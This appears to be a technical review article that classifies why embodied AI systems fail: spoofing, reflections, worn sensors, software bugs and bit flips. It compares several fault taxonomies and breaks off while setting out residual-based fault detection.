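# Classifying failure sources in embodied AI systems: external attacks and internal faults

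## How an embodied AI system works and what it means for it to fail

An embodied AI system is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses software that is at least partly learned to decide what to do, and acts physically. Delivery robots, drones and self-driving cars are examples. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's safety research, points out that robotics also includes preprogrammed and remotely operated machines, so a factory arm that repeats one fixed motion is a robot but not embodied AI.

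These systems can fail because people attack them, because their hardware or software is faulty, or because they meet conditions their designers didn't plan for. Preventing another failure requires knowing the source of the last one, since a defence or repair that works for one source may do nothing about another. The source also affects who is responsible, which could be the manufacturer, the operator, a supplier or an attacker.

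### From sensing to action

Most such machines run the same loop, many times a second. Sensors such as cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and satellite positioning receivers take readings. State estimation turns the readings into a best guess at the machine's position, its speed and the objects near it. A planner chooses a path, a controller converts the path into commands, and actuators such as motors and brakes carry the commands out. The machine has now moved slightly, and the loop starts again.

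Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a review of how computer-controlled physical systems withstand faults, writes the loop as three equations:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)

uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ)

Here x is the true state, u is the control input (the command to the actuators), y is the measurement, and k counts the time steps. The next state depends on the present state, the command and a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind. The measurement depends on the state and on sensor noise v. The controller π computes a command from a goal r and the state estimate x̂. No controller has access to x itself, so if x̂ is wrong, even a controller with no defects can drive the vehicle into a wall.

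Besides averaging its sensor readings, an estimator usually predicts what they should be. *Tram Positioning with Map-Enabled GNSS Data Reconciliation* (2025) describes a simple case in which the filter combines newly measured distances to the satellites with the distances it expects from the current x̂, then brings in a map of the track. The difference between the reported and predicted values is the residual, and a large residual is often the earliest sign that something is wrong. In machines where one neural network turns camera images into actions, x̂ may not exist as a number an engineer can read, which makes a wrong estimate harder to find.

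The loop depends partly on systems far from the machine. Feng and colleagues divide a connected self-driving car into four layers. The bottom layer contains sensors and actuators. The second contains the operating system and the software that passes messages between programs, and the third handles localisation, perception, planning and control. The top layer consists of cloud services: maps, fleet data, remote diagnostics and software updates. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, divides the same kind of machine into perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and agentic systems (software that carries out tasks over many steps). Neither division is the only correct one, and Feng and colleagues say so explicitly about theirs.

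Self-driving systems also include people. Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven American self-driving companies in February 2026, and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from his office, reports that all seven use remote staff to help vehicles through situations the software can't resolve. The staff mostly advise while the software drives, but Tesla told the senator that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company has about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to staff in the United States and 250 to staff abroad. At 30 miles per hour a car travels more than 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, so advice can be slightly out of date when it arrives. Several companies told Markey's office that a vehicle that can't reach its remote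 staff in time will typically pull over. This is a form of safe stop, a fallback in which a machine halts or pulls over when it can't continue safely.

### Ten metres off

Suppose that a delivery vehicle's position estimate is wrong, so that the position in x̂ differs from the position in x by 10 metres.

A position error of 10 metres is large for a self-driving car, and can place it on the wrong street or in a front garden. In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019) used US road geometry and vehicle sizes to calculate how far off a car's position can be before the car can no longer be sure of its lane. The sideways limit for passenger vehicles is 0.57 metres on freeways and 0.29 metres on local streets. Knowing only which road the vehicle is on requires less accuracy, but *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*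 (2022) still puts the limit at about 3 metres for local roads. A 10-metre error is plausible for satellite positioning on its own. *GPS Accuracy*, a page on the US government's GPS information site, gives a typical radius of 4.9 metres for smartphones under open sky, and warns that accuracy gets worse near buildings, bridges and trees.

At least four things could have produced the 10 metres.

Tall buildings may cause errors in satellite positioning. A positioning satellite broadcasts a known code, and the receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by timing the code's arrival. In a street between tall buildings, the direct path may be blocked while a reflection still reaches the receiver. The reflected signal has travelled further, so the calculated distance is too long. Kim and Seo (2026), in *Zonotope Shadow and Reflection Matching*, name such reflections as a cause of inaccurate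 positioning in urban areas.

Or the receiver may be failing, perhaps because a component has aged. The software may have a bug, such as an error in converting between two map coordinate systems that shifts every position by the same amount. Or somebody may be spoofing the receiver, which means feeding it a false signal that it accepts as real.

In all four cases x̂ is wrong by the same 10 metres, and the planner and controller respond in the same way, but the repairs differ. Reflections call for a better method, since nothing in the vehicle is broken. Kim and Seo use knowledge of the surrounding buildings to work out where signals would be blocked or reflected, which makes the reflections evidence about the receiver's position. A technician can replace a failing receiver in an afternoon. A bug needs a patch on every vehicle that runs the same version. Stopping a spoofer requires some way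 of checking that the signal is genuine, and possibly police involvement. A new receiver of the same model or a patch to the coordinate conversion would not help. Feng and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in lidar, where a hostile laser pulse and an accidental reflection can trigger the same misperception.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separately defines "fault", "error" and "failure", which people use more or less interchangeably in everyday speech. These definitions make it easier to say what the four cases share.

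A failure is an event in which the system's behaviour departs from correct service, such as the delivery vehicle mounting the kerb or leaving a parcel with the wrong household. An error is a wrong state of the system that may lead to a failure. In the example, the error is that x̂ is off by 10 metres. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which here is whichever of the four causes put x̂ off.

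Many errors never become failures. The 10-metre error may do no harm if the vehicle is parked with its motor off, or if its cameras keep it in lane regardless of the satellite receiver's output. Faults can also stay dormant. The bad coordinate conversion might be in the software for a year before the vehicle enters a district where that code runs.

A fault is an "adjudged or hypothesized" cause, so someone has to infer it and decide how far back to look. A log file can show that x̂ jumped by 10 metres at 9:14, but not why. If the signal did bounce off an office block, the investigator could identify the fault as the reflection, the receiver that accepted it, the estimator that gave the receiver too much weight, or the manager who left out a second positioning sensor to save money. All of these contributed. Avizienis and colleagues count some deliberate trade-offs like the manager's as faults,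 even without malice, and note that people often recognise them as faults only after something has gone wrong. They expect that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether somebody was professionally incompetent.

People can disagree about whether a system has failed. Avizienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for rather than by its written specification, because the specification may itself be wrong. A delivery vehicle that leaves parcels in the rain has arguably failed, even if it followed its specification exactly.

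Bulusu uses these terms differently. He defines a fault as any deviation of a signal from its proper value, whether the signal belongs to a sensor, an actuator or the software. An error is the resulting mistake in the estimated state, and a failure occurs when such mistakes violate a condition critical to safety or to the mission. By these definitions, the overlong distance reading is already the fault. This is convenient for an engineer who wants to detect faults automatically, because any deviation counts as a fault without further judgement. But it leaves open whether a building, a worn part or a criminal caused the deviation, which a classification of sources is supposed to settle.

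A vulnerability is an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm. Avizienis and colleagues first say that an external fault can cause an error only if a vulnerability is already present, but later in the same paper they say this is only "usually" so. The weaker version seems safer, since it would be odd to call a vehicle faulty because it can't withstand a collapsing bridge. The spoofer and the office block can both do harm because the vehicle's estimator trusts satellite signals without checking them against anything else. Quite often, then, a failure has both an external and an internal cause, so asking which one it was can be a bad question.

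### Where the boundary runs

What counts as inside or outside a system depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary, which Avizienis and colleagues define as the frontier between a system and its environment. They also treat every component as a system in its own right, so the analyst can draw the boundary at whatever level suits the question.

Whether a fault is internal or external can depend on where the system boundary is drawn. Avizienis and colleagues list GPS among the infrastructure that surrounds a system, so if the system is the delivery vehicle, a fault that makes a satellite broadcast the wrong time is external. If the system is a "navigation service" that consists of the satellites, the receiver, the map and the software, the same fault is internal. If the system is only the estimator, the failing receiver is external to it, because one component's failure reaches the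 next component as an external fault. The spoofer is external in all three cases.

Organisations draw such lines for practical reasons. According to *GPS Accuracy*, the US government's accuracy commitment covers the signals in space, not receivers. The government promises a global average error in the satellites' ranging signal of at most 2.0 metres, 95% of the time. If reflections then throw the delivery vehicle off by 10 metres, the delivery service has failed even though GPS has met that commitment.

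The same problem arises with remote staff. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, is examining a case from Austin, Texas. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. If we draw the boundary around the car, the agent's answer looks like an external fault and the car's reliance on it looks like the vulnerability, though Waymo maintains that its software can reject such advice. If we draw the boundary around Waymo's whole driving service, the answer is an internal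 fault. An engineer debugging the car would probably want the narrow boundary, while a parent in Austin would want the wide one.

The choice can even determine whether there seems to be a fault at all. During a power cut one Saturday in December, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but some of them also asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests piled up until responses ran late. According to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the resulting gridlock, in which some robotaxis blocked others, may be hard to clear if the operator treats each vehicle as independent instead of as part of a broader system. The delay came from outside any single car but from within the fleet, because the cars' own requests caused it.

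### Safety and security

Avizienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. They define security as the combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability, or in effect protection against unauthorised access, unauthorised changes and denial of service. Someone who copies customers' addresses from the delivery vehicle's memory breaches its security without injuring anyone, while worn brakes endanger pedestrians even when no intruder is involved.

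Many engineers instead separate safety from security by cause. In the traditional division that Feng and colleagues describe, safety deals with random faults and unintended interactions, and security deals with deliberate attacks. This makes spoofing purely a security matter, but it would be strange to exclude safety when a spoofed signal sends the delivery vehicle across a pavement full of people. Feng and colleagues count lidar spoofing as both a security incident and a safety incident, and mention that Chinese has a single word for the two ideas. Defining safety by its consequences handles such cases better, because a safety failure can then be caused by an attacker.

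The two aims can also conflict, and Avizienis and colleagues name availability and safety as attributes that may do so. For example, a delivery vehicle that makes a safe stop whenever x̂ looks doubtful protects the people around it but delivers parcels late. An attacker who only wants to stop the deliveries can do so by making x̂ look doubtful, without causing a crash.

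## What counts as external, internal, malicious and accidental

Whether a fault is external is separate from whether it is malicious. An attacker outside the vehicle who makes x̂ look doubtful causes a fault that is both, but many faults are only one. Fog is external but accidental. A saboteur on the manufacturer's staff can create a malicious internal fault by hiding a harmful program in the vehicle before it leaves the factory.

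Researchers have proposed several schemes for classifying faults, which differ mainly in the distinctions they make. The 10-metre position error is a fair test of these schemes because each of its four possible causes needs a different remedy.

### Eight viewpoints on a fault

Avizienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values. Four concern the fault's origin: whether it arose in development or in operation (phase), inside or outside the system (boundary), from nature or from people (cause), and in hardware or software (dimension). Three concern the people involved: whether they wanted to do harm (objective), whether they meant to do what they did (intent), and whether they had an accident or lacked the competence for the job (capability). The eighth is whether the fault is permanent or temporary (persistence).

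For the four causes of the 10-metre error, the viewpoints give the following values. A dash means that the viewpoint doesn't apply.

| Viewpoint | Reflection off a building | Ageing receiver | Coordinate bug | Spoofed signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | operational | operational | development | operational |
| Boundary | external | internal | internal | external |
| Cause | natural | natural | human-made | human-made |
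| Dimension | hardware | hardware | software | unclear |
| Objective | – | – | nonmalicious | malicious |
| Intent | – | – | nondeliberate | – |
| Capability | – | – | accident or incompetence | – |
| Persistence | transient | permanent | permanent | transient |

No two columns are the same, as we would want from a scheme meant to guide repairs, but some of the entries are debatable. Natural faults arise without human participation. "Natural" seems the closer label for the reflection because the bounce is ordinary physics, even though people built the office block. The choice between hardware and software fits signals badly, since neither a reflection nor a spoofed signal damages a circuit or changes a program. Avizienis and colleagues class all natural faults as hardware faults, so the reflection is a hardware fault by definition, but the spoofed signal still has no obvious value.

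Eight viewpoints with two values each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but most make no sense. Natural faults have no objective, intent or capability, and Avizienis and colleagues don't apply intent or capability to malicious faults either. These rules cut the number to 96. If natural faults are always hardware faults, and external faults arise only once a system is in use, 66 remain. Avizienis and colleagues judged 31 combinations likely and left room for others to add more.

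An exploit, which is a script that uses a software flaw to get into a system, involves two faults with different labels. When an intruder runs it, the exploit is an operational, external, human-made, malicious software fault. The flaw it uses might be a buffer (a block of memory) whose limits the program never checks. This is a developmental, internal, human-made, nonmalicious, nondeliberate and permanent software fault. Only capability is left open, because the programmer may have had a bad day or may have been unfit for the job.

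So a single break-in involves two faults with opposite values for phase, boundary and objective. The labels also separate superficially similar attacks. Avizienis and colleagues mention an intruder who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer until its errors let him past the software's protections. That fault is external and malicious, like the exploit, but it is a hardware fault, and a software patch would not prevent the chip from heating up.

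### Boundary and objective

People often confuse two of the viewpoints, boundary and objective. Crossing them gives four cells. The numbers below show how many of the 31 likely classes fall into each cell, counting natural faults as accidental.

| | Malicious | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| **External** | a spoofed signal (4 classes) | fog, radiation, an operator's slip (14 classes) |
| **Internal** | a planted backdoor (2 classes) | a worn bearing, a bug (11 classes) |

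A backdoor is a hidden way in or hidden behaviour that someone has built into a system on purpose. "Accidental" here means that nobody intended harm, so it includes incompetence, which Avizienis and colleagues separate from accidents.

External attacks and internal faults cover only two of the four cells and 15 of the 31 classes, so whether a failure source is external or internal is a separate question from whether it is an attack or a fault. An engineer who assumes that all external sources are malicious and all internal ones are accidental will look for an attacker when the cause is fog, and won't look for a backdoor.

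External accidents have the most classes, fourteen, and twelve of them involve people who interfere with a working machine without meaning to harm it. Some press the wrong button. Others knowingly break a procedure to get out of an unforeseen situation without foreseeing the consequences, so a fault can be deliberate without being malicious. The number of classes in a cell doesn't show how often such faults happen.

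Some faults are hard to classify because the answer depends on where the system boundary lies. A corrupt administrator at the delivery company is an insider in the everyday sense, but Avizienis and colleagues count the people who run a system as part of its environment. If he abuses his access to the vehicle, they would therefore classify the intrusion as an external fault. If the boundary is drawn around the whole delivery company, the fault is internal.

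Malicious code can be an internal or an external fault, depending on when it enters the system. A logic bomb, which is code that waits for a set moment or event before it does damage, is an internal fault if a developer plants it. A worm that reaches a vehicle over a network is an external fault, even though both end up in the same memory. The distinction is hard to draw for a self-driving car, which receives new software throughout its life. Avizienis and colleagues make it harder by treating maintenance, including any modification during use, as development. Malicious code in an official update would then be internal, while the same code sent by a stranger over the same radio link would be external. It seems simplest to call the worm's arrival an external fault and the worm, once it is in memory, an internal one.

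Avizienis and colleagues reserve the word "attack" for a malicious external fault, so a planted backdoor would involve no attack until someone used it. That seems too narrow, because whoever planted the backdoor did so in order to misuse the system or make it fail. If "attack" covers any deliberate attempt to do either, planting the backdoor is an attack and the backdoor itself is the resulting internal fault.

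Whether a fault is malicious can also depend on which system we are classifying. Suppose a lorry driver carries a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out satellite signals, to hide from his employer's tracking device. The jammer also prevents a delivery vehicle behind him from determining its position. The driver is attacking the tracker, but he has probably never noticed the delivery vehicle, so for that vehicle the fault is external and accidental.

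The scheme dates from 2004, but it fits learned software reasonably well because its human-made faults include omissions. If nobody put pictures of cyclists at night into the training data, the vehicle's failure to recognise them results from an omission during development. If somebody secretly added mislabelled pictures to cause the same failure, the fault is malicious. Many safety engineers would call the non-malicious case a functional insufficiency, a performance limit that causes a hazard although nothing is broken.

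### How robots fail in the field

Avizienis and colleagues wrote mainly about computing and communication systems. At about the same time, Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy of the University of South Florida were collecting records of how mobile robots break down.

Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, examined two years of records from 13 robots and found an average of 8 hours between failures. The robots were available less than half of the time. For the robots that worked in the field, the platform was the source of 42% of failures and the control system was the source of 29%. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, examined three years of data on 15 robots. The average time between failures had risen to 24 hours and availability to 54%, and the control system had become the most common source of failures, at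 32%. They warn that the intervals varied so widely that the averages don't reliably predict future failures.

Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, combined ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles used in military work and urban search and rescue, including the rescue effort at the World Trade Center. The vehicles ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours before something failed. Half of the failures in one study came from the effectors, the parts a robot uses to move or act on its surroundings, while 54% in another came from the control system. An engineer therefore can't assume that the ranking of causes for one robot holds for another. Some of the variation may also come from how failures are counted, since Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, notes that the average depends on what counts as a failure.

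These robots are two decades old, and people were probably driving many of them remotely, since limited video bandwidth was a common problem. The figures are therefore poor evidence about a modern self-driving car, though the classification is less dated.

*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) describes a taxonomy that separates physical failures from human failures. It sorts physical failures by component (effectors, sensors, control system, power or communications), by whether the failure ends the mission, and by whether the crew can repair it with the tools that travel with the robot. Human failures divide into design failures, which people introduce when they build or modify the robot, and interaction failures, which they introduce when they use it. An interaction failure can be a mistake, where someone does the wrong thing, or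 a slip, where someone tries to do the right thing and fails. Carlson examined 44 failures and found more slips than mistakes among the human ones.

This scheme helps a repair crew decide what to pack, because it identifies which components fail and which of them the crew can fix on the spot. Carlson reports that two-thirds of the failures in two earlier studies were repairable in the field.

Carlson also overstates the taxonomy's coverage by presenting it as sufficient for any failure that a ground robot may meet in the field. Its category of interaction failures covers only unintended violations of procedure. As Honig and Oron-Gilad point out, the scheme leaves out deliberate violations, such as directing a robot to run into a wall, and the uncertainties that come from a changing environment. Their own taxonomy puts both under "interaction failures", so deliberate attacks share a category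 with mistakes such as forgetting to switch the robot off.

More recent work with field data also lacks a category for attackers. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed 445 deployments of Sentry, an underwater research robot. Something departed from the plan in 192 deployments (43%), but only 24 (5.4% of the total) ended in an aborted mission. They attributed each failure to hardware, software, the environment or human error, none of which accounted for a majority. Leaving out attackers may be harmless for a robot at the bottom of the sea, but it would be a serious omission for one on a city street.

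Sorting failures this way also takes considerable judgement. Thierauf and Scheutz had two language models classify the dive reports. The models agreed fully on 264 of 387 multi-step categorisations, and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand. In one report, a methane sensor attached to the outside of the robot caused so much uneven drag that the robot wandered off its survey lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. We could blame the hardware, the person who mounted the sensor, or control software that nobody had adjusted for the extra drag.

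### Exogenous and endogenous vulnerabilities

*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers machines that hardly existed when the older taxonomies appeared, including robots that take instructions from language models. It divides vulnerabilities into three groups. Exogenous vulnerabilities come from the system's surroundings or from malicious outsiders, and endogenous ones arise within the system. Inter-dimensional vulnerabilities arise when external and internal factors combine to make the system more fragile.

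The term "exogenous vulnerability" is contradictory because a vulnerability is internal by definition. Xing and colleagues seem to mean something closer to "source of risk", and the scheme is easier to follow with that substitution.

A larger problem is that some failures appear under both headings. Xing and colleagues link sensor failures in autonomous vehicles to fatal accidents under the exogenous heading and to accidents again under the endogenous heading, citing the same source both times. A sensor can fail for external or internal reasons, but they give no rule for deciding which kind a particular accident involved. They also list a worker's death at a Volkswagen plant as exogenous, although they attribute it to a malfunctioning robot and a failure of its safety protocols.

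The exogenous category also groups weather with attacks. Xing and colleagues say in a single sentence that environmental changes and adversarial perturbations (small alterations to an input that someone designs to mislead a learned model) can deceive a neural network. They later include rain, fog, snow and stray reflections in a list of techniques for attacking distance sensors, arguing that attackers can exploit them. Attackers may be able to do so, but fog is not timed to cause a failure, and testing a camera in fog reveals little about how it would perform against an opponent who studies it and adapts to its defences.

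Xing and colleagues also sort attacks by the kind of vulnerability involved. They class data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data, as exogenous. They class supply-chain attacks, in which someone inserts malicious code or components during manufacture or development, as endogenous. Yet both attacks corrupt the product before it goes into use, and the damage remains inside it. Under the eight viewpoints, both resulting faults are developmental, internal, human-made and malicious.

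The inter-dimensional group covers failures that have both an external and an internal cause, such as a network attack that exploits a software flaw, or heat or humidity that makes hardware wear out faster. This definition could also cover failures classed as exogenous. For example, Xing and colleagues class the hijacking of a drone by GPS spoofing as exogenous, but it also depends on an internal weakness, because the drone accepts the false signal.

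The scheme is useful as a checklist. A team that worked through every heading would consider tampering, network attacks, worn joints, misunderstood instructions and unfamiliar surroundings, and most teams probably overlook at least one of these. But anyone who uses the headings to count accidents risks counting some twice.

### Origin, layer and effect

Bulusu avoids much of this overlap by recording three separate facts about each disturbance: its origin, layer and effect. The origin is unintentional, adversarial or control-semantic. The layer is where the disturbance first becomes visible or actionable. It can be the physical process, the sensors, the estimator, the controller, the firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) or the network. The effect is a corrupted value, disrupted timing, or a mismatch between the machine and its model of itself. These categories allow 54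 combinations (3 × 6 × 3).

GPS spoofing, for example, has an adversarial origin, appears at the sensor layer and corrupts a value. If an attacker sends false steering commands over a car's internal network, the origin and effect are the same, but the layer is the network. If the attacker delays genuine messages instead, the effect is on their timing rather than their values.

A control-semantic failure occurs when the software's assumptions about the machine no longer match the machine. For example, a drone's controller uses numbers called gains to set how strongly it reacts to a deviation, and engineers tune them for a certain weight. If the drone picks up a heavy load and its firmware keeps the old gains, the drone can become unstable without a broken part, an attacker or an ordinary bug. Sentry's methane sensor fits this category much better than hardware, software, environment or human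 mistake.

Bulusu's three axes are not quite independent, although he calls them orthogonal. He explains a control-semantic origin as a mismatch between models and reality, and "model mismatch" is also one of the three effects. The origins are also hard to separate from each other. He classes sensor drift as unintentional and calibration drift as control-semantic, but a drifting sensor is often why a calibration no longer holds.

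The scheme is mainly useful for planning defences, because Bulusu places defences in the same space as faults. For example, an estimator that keeps working when a few sensors report arbitrary values protects against adversarial value corruption at the sensors. A monitor that checks the firmware's instructions protects a different region and does not stop a spoofed signal. An engineer can mark the regions that a vehicle's defences cover to see which remain unprotected.

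*Safety in Embodied AI* sorts threats by five stages, from perception to agentic systems, because each added capability gives attackers another target. A face-recognition lock exposes only its sensing, while a robot with memory and software tools exposes those as well. An error in perception can also spread to every later stage.

This arrangement suits a developer who is responsible for one stage and wants to know what can go wrong there. It helps much less with ordinary breakdowns. Nearly all of the 13 entries in the survey's summary of threats are attacks. One exception is cascading failure, which can begin when a self-modifying agent erodes its own alignment. There is no entry for a mechanical fault such as a worn bearing. Backdoors have three entries, under perception, planning and action, because the survey classifies them by the stage they corrupt and not by how they got in.

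### The 10-metre error in the other schemes

The four causes of the position error fall into the remaining schemes as follows.

| Scheme | Reflection off a building | Ageing receiver | Coordinate bug | Spoofed signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Murphy | no clear place | physical, sensor | human, design | no place |
| Xing and colleagues | exogenous, environment | endogenous, but sensor failures also appear as exogenous | endogenous, software | exogenous, cybersecurity |
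| Bulusu | unintentional, sensors, value | unintentional, sensors, value | probably control-semantic, estimator, value | adversarial, sensors, value |
| *Safety in Embodied AI* | perception, no entry | perception, no entry | no entry | perception, sensor attack |

Carlson and Murphy could count the reflection as a design failure by arguing that the designers should have expected tall buildings. They do name platforms built for a narrow range of conditions as a common cause of trouble. But that reasoning would make almost any surprise from the environment the designer's fault, even one that no reasonable designer would have foreseen.

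The coordinate bug is hard to classify under Bulusu's scheme. His unintentional faults arise from natural sources such as noise, wear and weather, and a programming mistake isn't a natural source. His "control-semantic" category is closer, since the software reads a position in one coordinate system as if it belonged to another, but he introduces that category partly to describe problems that arise without an explicit bug.

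He also gives the reflection and the ageing receiver identical descriptions, because his classification has no axis for the system boundary. The difference matters when the vehicle is repaired at the depot, since a new receiver fixes the ageing fault but not the reflection. It may not matter while the vehicle is moving, because both causes corrupt the same measurement, and an estimator that compares that measurement with the cameras and the map may be able to reject it without identifying the cause.

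## Internal faults and the methods that tolerate them

How a part behaves after it fails largely determines which methods can tolerate the fault and how many spare parts they need. If an ageing receiver stops sending positions, the software can detect this at once and fall back on the cameras and the map. But if the receiver keeps sending plausible positions that are 10 metres off, the software has to work out that something is wrong before it can respond.

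### How parts degrade

A biased sensor is wrong by a constant amount, like a receiver that always reports a position 2 metres too far north. If the bias grows over time, engineers call it drift. Bulusu warns that drift may go unnoticed until a controller reaches the limit of what it can command or the machine starts to oscillate. A noisy sensor's readings vary more than they should, though their average may still be right.

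A stuck sensor keeps reporting the same value even when the quantity it measures changes. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026), which presents a collection of drone flight logs, lists stuck and drifting sensors as particularly challenging faults. One difficulty is that a stuck reading can be correct for a while. A delivery vehicle waiting at a red light should keep reporting the same position, so a receiver that freezes there appears to work until the vehicle moves.

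Sensors also drop out, for example when vibration works a connector loose. Dirt on a camera or lidar window causes a partial dropout by hiding some of the scene. Dirt is hard to classify as external or internal because it comes from the road but stays on the vehicle and calls for much the same response as a scratched lens.

Even an accurate reading can mislead if its timestamp is wrong. Bulusu mentions clocks that drift apart, so that the controller combines readings from different moments. At 30 miles per hour, a timestamp error of 100 milliseconds shifts a car's estimated position by 1.3 metres along the road.

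Actuators wear too. Motors lose torque, valves stick, and worn gears develop backlash, which is play between the teeth that absorbs small movements. The controller may compensate for the wear for some time. If the brakes weaken, it can command harder braking and still stop the vehicle in the right place, so an engineer who looks only at the vehicle's path will miss the problem. Comparing each braking command with the resulting deceleration would reveal it.

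A bit error in computing hardware changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. A particle of cosmic radiation can flip a bit without damaging the chip, while a defective memory cell may store the same bit incorrectly every time. The first fault is external and the second is internal, but engineers treat them together because mostly the same defences work against both.

The harm a flipped bit does depends on which bit it is. Suppose a vehicle's computer stores the distance to an obstacle, 10 metres, in the usual 32-bit format for decimal numbers. Flipping the lowest bit changes the distance by about a thousandth of a millimetre. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, changes the distance to practically zero, and the vehicle may brake hard even though the obstacle is still 10 metres away.

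Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each number. The usual kind can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but it doesn't protect calculations inside the processor. Some safety-critical chips therefore run the same instructions on two processor cores and compare the results. A mismatch shows that one core is wrong but not which one, so the computer has to restart or hand over to another computer.

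### Bugs in robot software

Software doesn't wear out. A bug is present from the day someone writes it, and a new computer running the same program has it too.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. They searched the accepted code changes up to mid-2019 for words such as "fix" and "error" and found 766 candidates. Two researchers separately read each one and labelled its cause, symptom and affected component, then settled their disagreements. The study identified 499 bugs, 243 in Apollo and 256 in Autoware, although removing duplicates lowers the Autoware figure to 211.

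Wrongly implemented algorithms caused 139 of the 499 bugs, and wrong configurations caused 136. Planning had the most bugs of any component (135), followed by perception (83) and localisation (57). In 140 cases the bug directly affected how the car drove, for instance its speed or lane position. Another 81 were build errors, which stop engineers from turning the source code into a working program and so can't hurt anyone on the road. Only five reports explicitly mentioned a safety or security problem, but Garcia and colleagues think many of the driving bugs were probably safety-critical.

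These counts cover only bugs that developers noticed and fixed, so they depend on where the developers looked. Only six were concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Garcia and colleagues infer that such bugs are probably rare. That seems doubtful, because they often appear only under particular timing, and a developer who can't reproduce a bug may never fix it.

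Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which separate programs exchange messages. For *ROBUST*, Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2024) collected 221 bugs from ROS software, including code for a mobile base, industrial arms and drones. They rebuilt each faulty version so that other researchers could run it, and gave some bugs more than one label. General programming mistakes appeared in 123 bugs, and faults in building or deploying the software in 77. Thirty-seven bugs arose because something changed and the rest of the code wasn't updated to match. Concurrency faults appeared in 20, a much larger share than in the driving systems.

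Some of these bugs are very small. In one, a wrong parameter name made a robot report its coordinates (x, y, z) as (x, x, x). In another, a program forgot to put a timestamp on its messages about the robot's joints, so the recipients ignored them as out of date. More than half of the fixes changed 12 lines or fewer. Of the 156 fixed bugs that caused failures at start-up or during operation, only 15 had a fix that included a test that might catch the same mistake later.

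Both collections are now most useful as baselines. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) returned to Apollo and Autoware and examined 1,331 fixes made up to November 2023. The largest group, at 22.9%, improved path planning, and 13.6% corrected how data passed through the program. These percentages describe repairs rather than the causes of the bugs, which the study labelled separately, so the difference from 2020 should not be read as a trend. Three-quarters of the fixes come from Autoware, and the study includes only fixes that changed a single file, which leaves out some of the most complex bugs.

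One example is a bug in code meant to tolerate a fault. When perception messages arrived too late, the program should have discarded the old ones, but it cleared messages from an external source instead, so the outdated perception data stayed in use.

*An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examined 885 bugs from 80 projects, covering robots closer to the current idea of embodied AI. About three-quarters of the bugs (657) affected functions characteristic of these robots, such as grasping, learning and detailed simulation, but only 118 had causes specific to them. The other 767 had traditional causes, such as variables set to the wrong value (174), missing or misused access checks (165) and misuse of programming interfaces (124). The code around a learned model therefore still seems to fail mostly for the same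 reasons as other software, although bug reports do not reliably record cases where a network misreads a scene while its code is correct.

Many bugs arise from interactions between components. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study of 235 bugs in openpilot, a driver-assistance system that can be fitted to ordinary cars. The largest group, 31%, involved the interface with different car models. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identified 364 bugs in how robot programs interact with each other, with hardware and with their surroundings, and analysed 121 of them. Developers who test each component alone will miss many of these bugs.

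### Detecting a fault from its residual

Testing removes some faults before a machine goes into use. The machine has to handle the rest while it runs, and Kabaoglu and Sariel describe three steps for doing so. Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation locates the part responsible, and identification estimates the size of the fault.

Detection usually starts with the residual between a sensor's report and a model's prediction. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, set out the mathematics for linear systems. In the notation used earlier, the measurement and residual are:

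yₖ = C xₖ + vₖ + δₖ

rₖ = yₖ − C x̂ₖ

The matrix C converts a state into the reading a perfect sensor would give, v is ordinary sensor noise, and δ is whatever a fault adds. If there is no fault and the model is right, the residual has mean zero and a known covariance matrix Σ.

The chi-squared test turns the residual into a single number:

zₖ = rₖᵀ Σ⁻¹ rₖ

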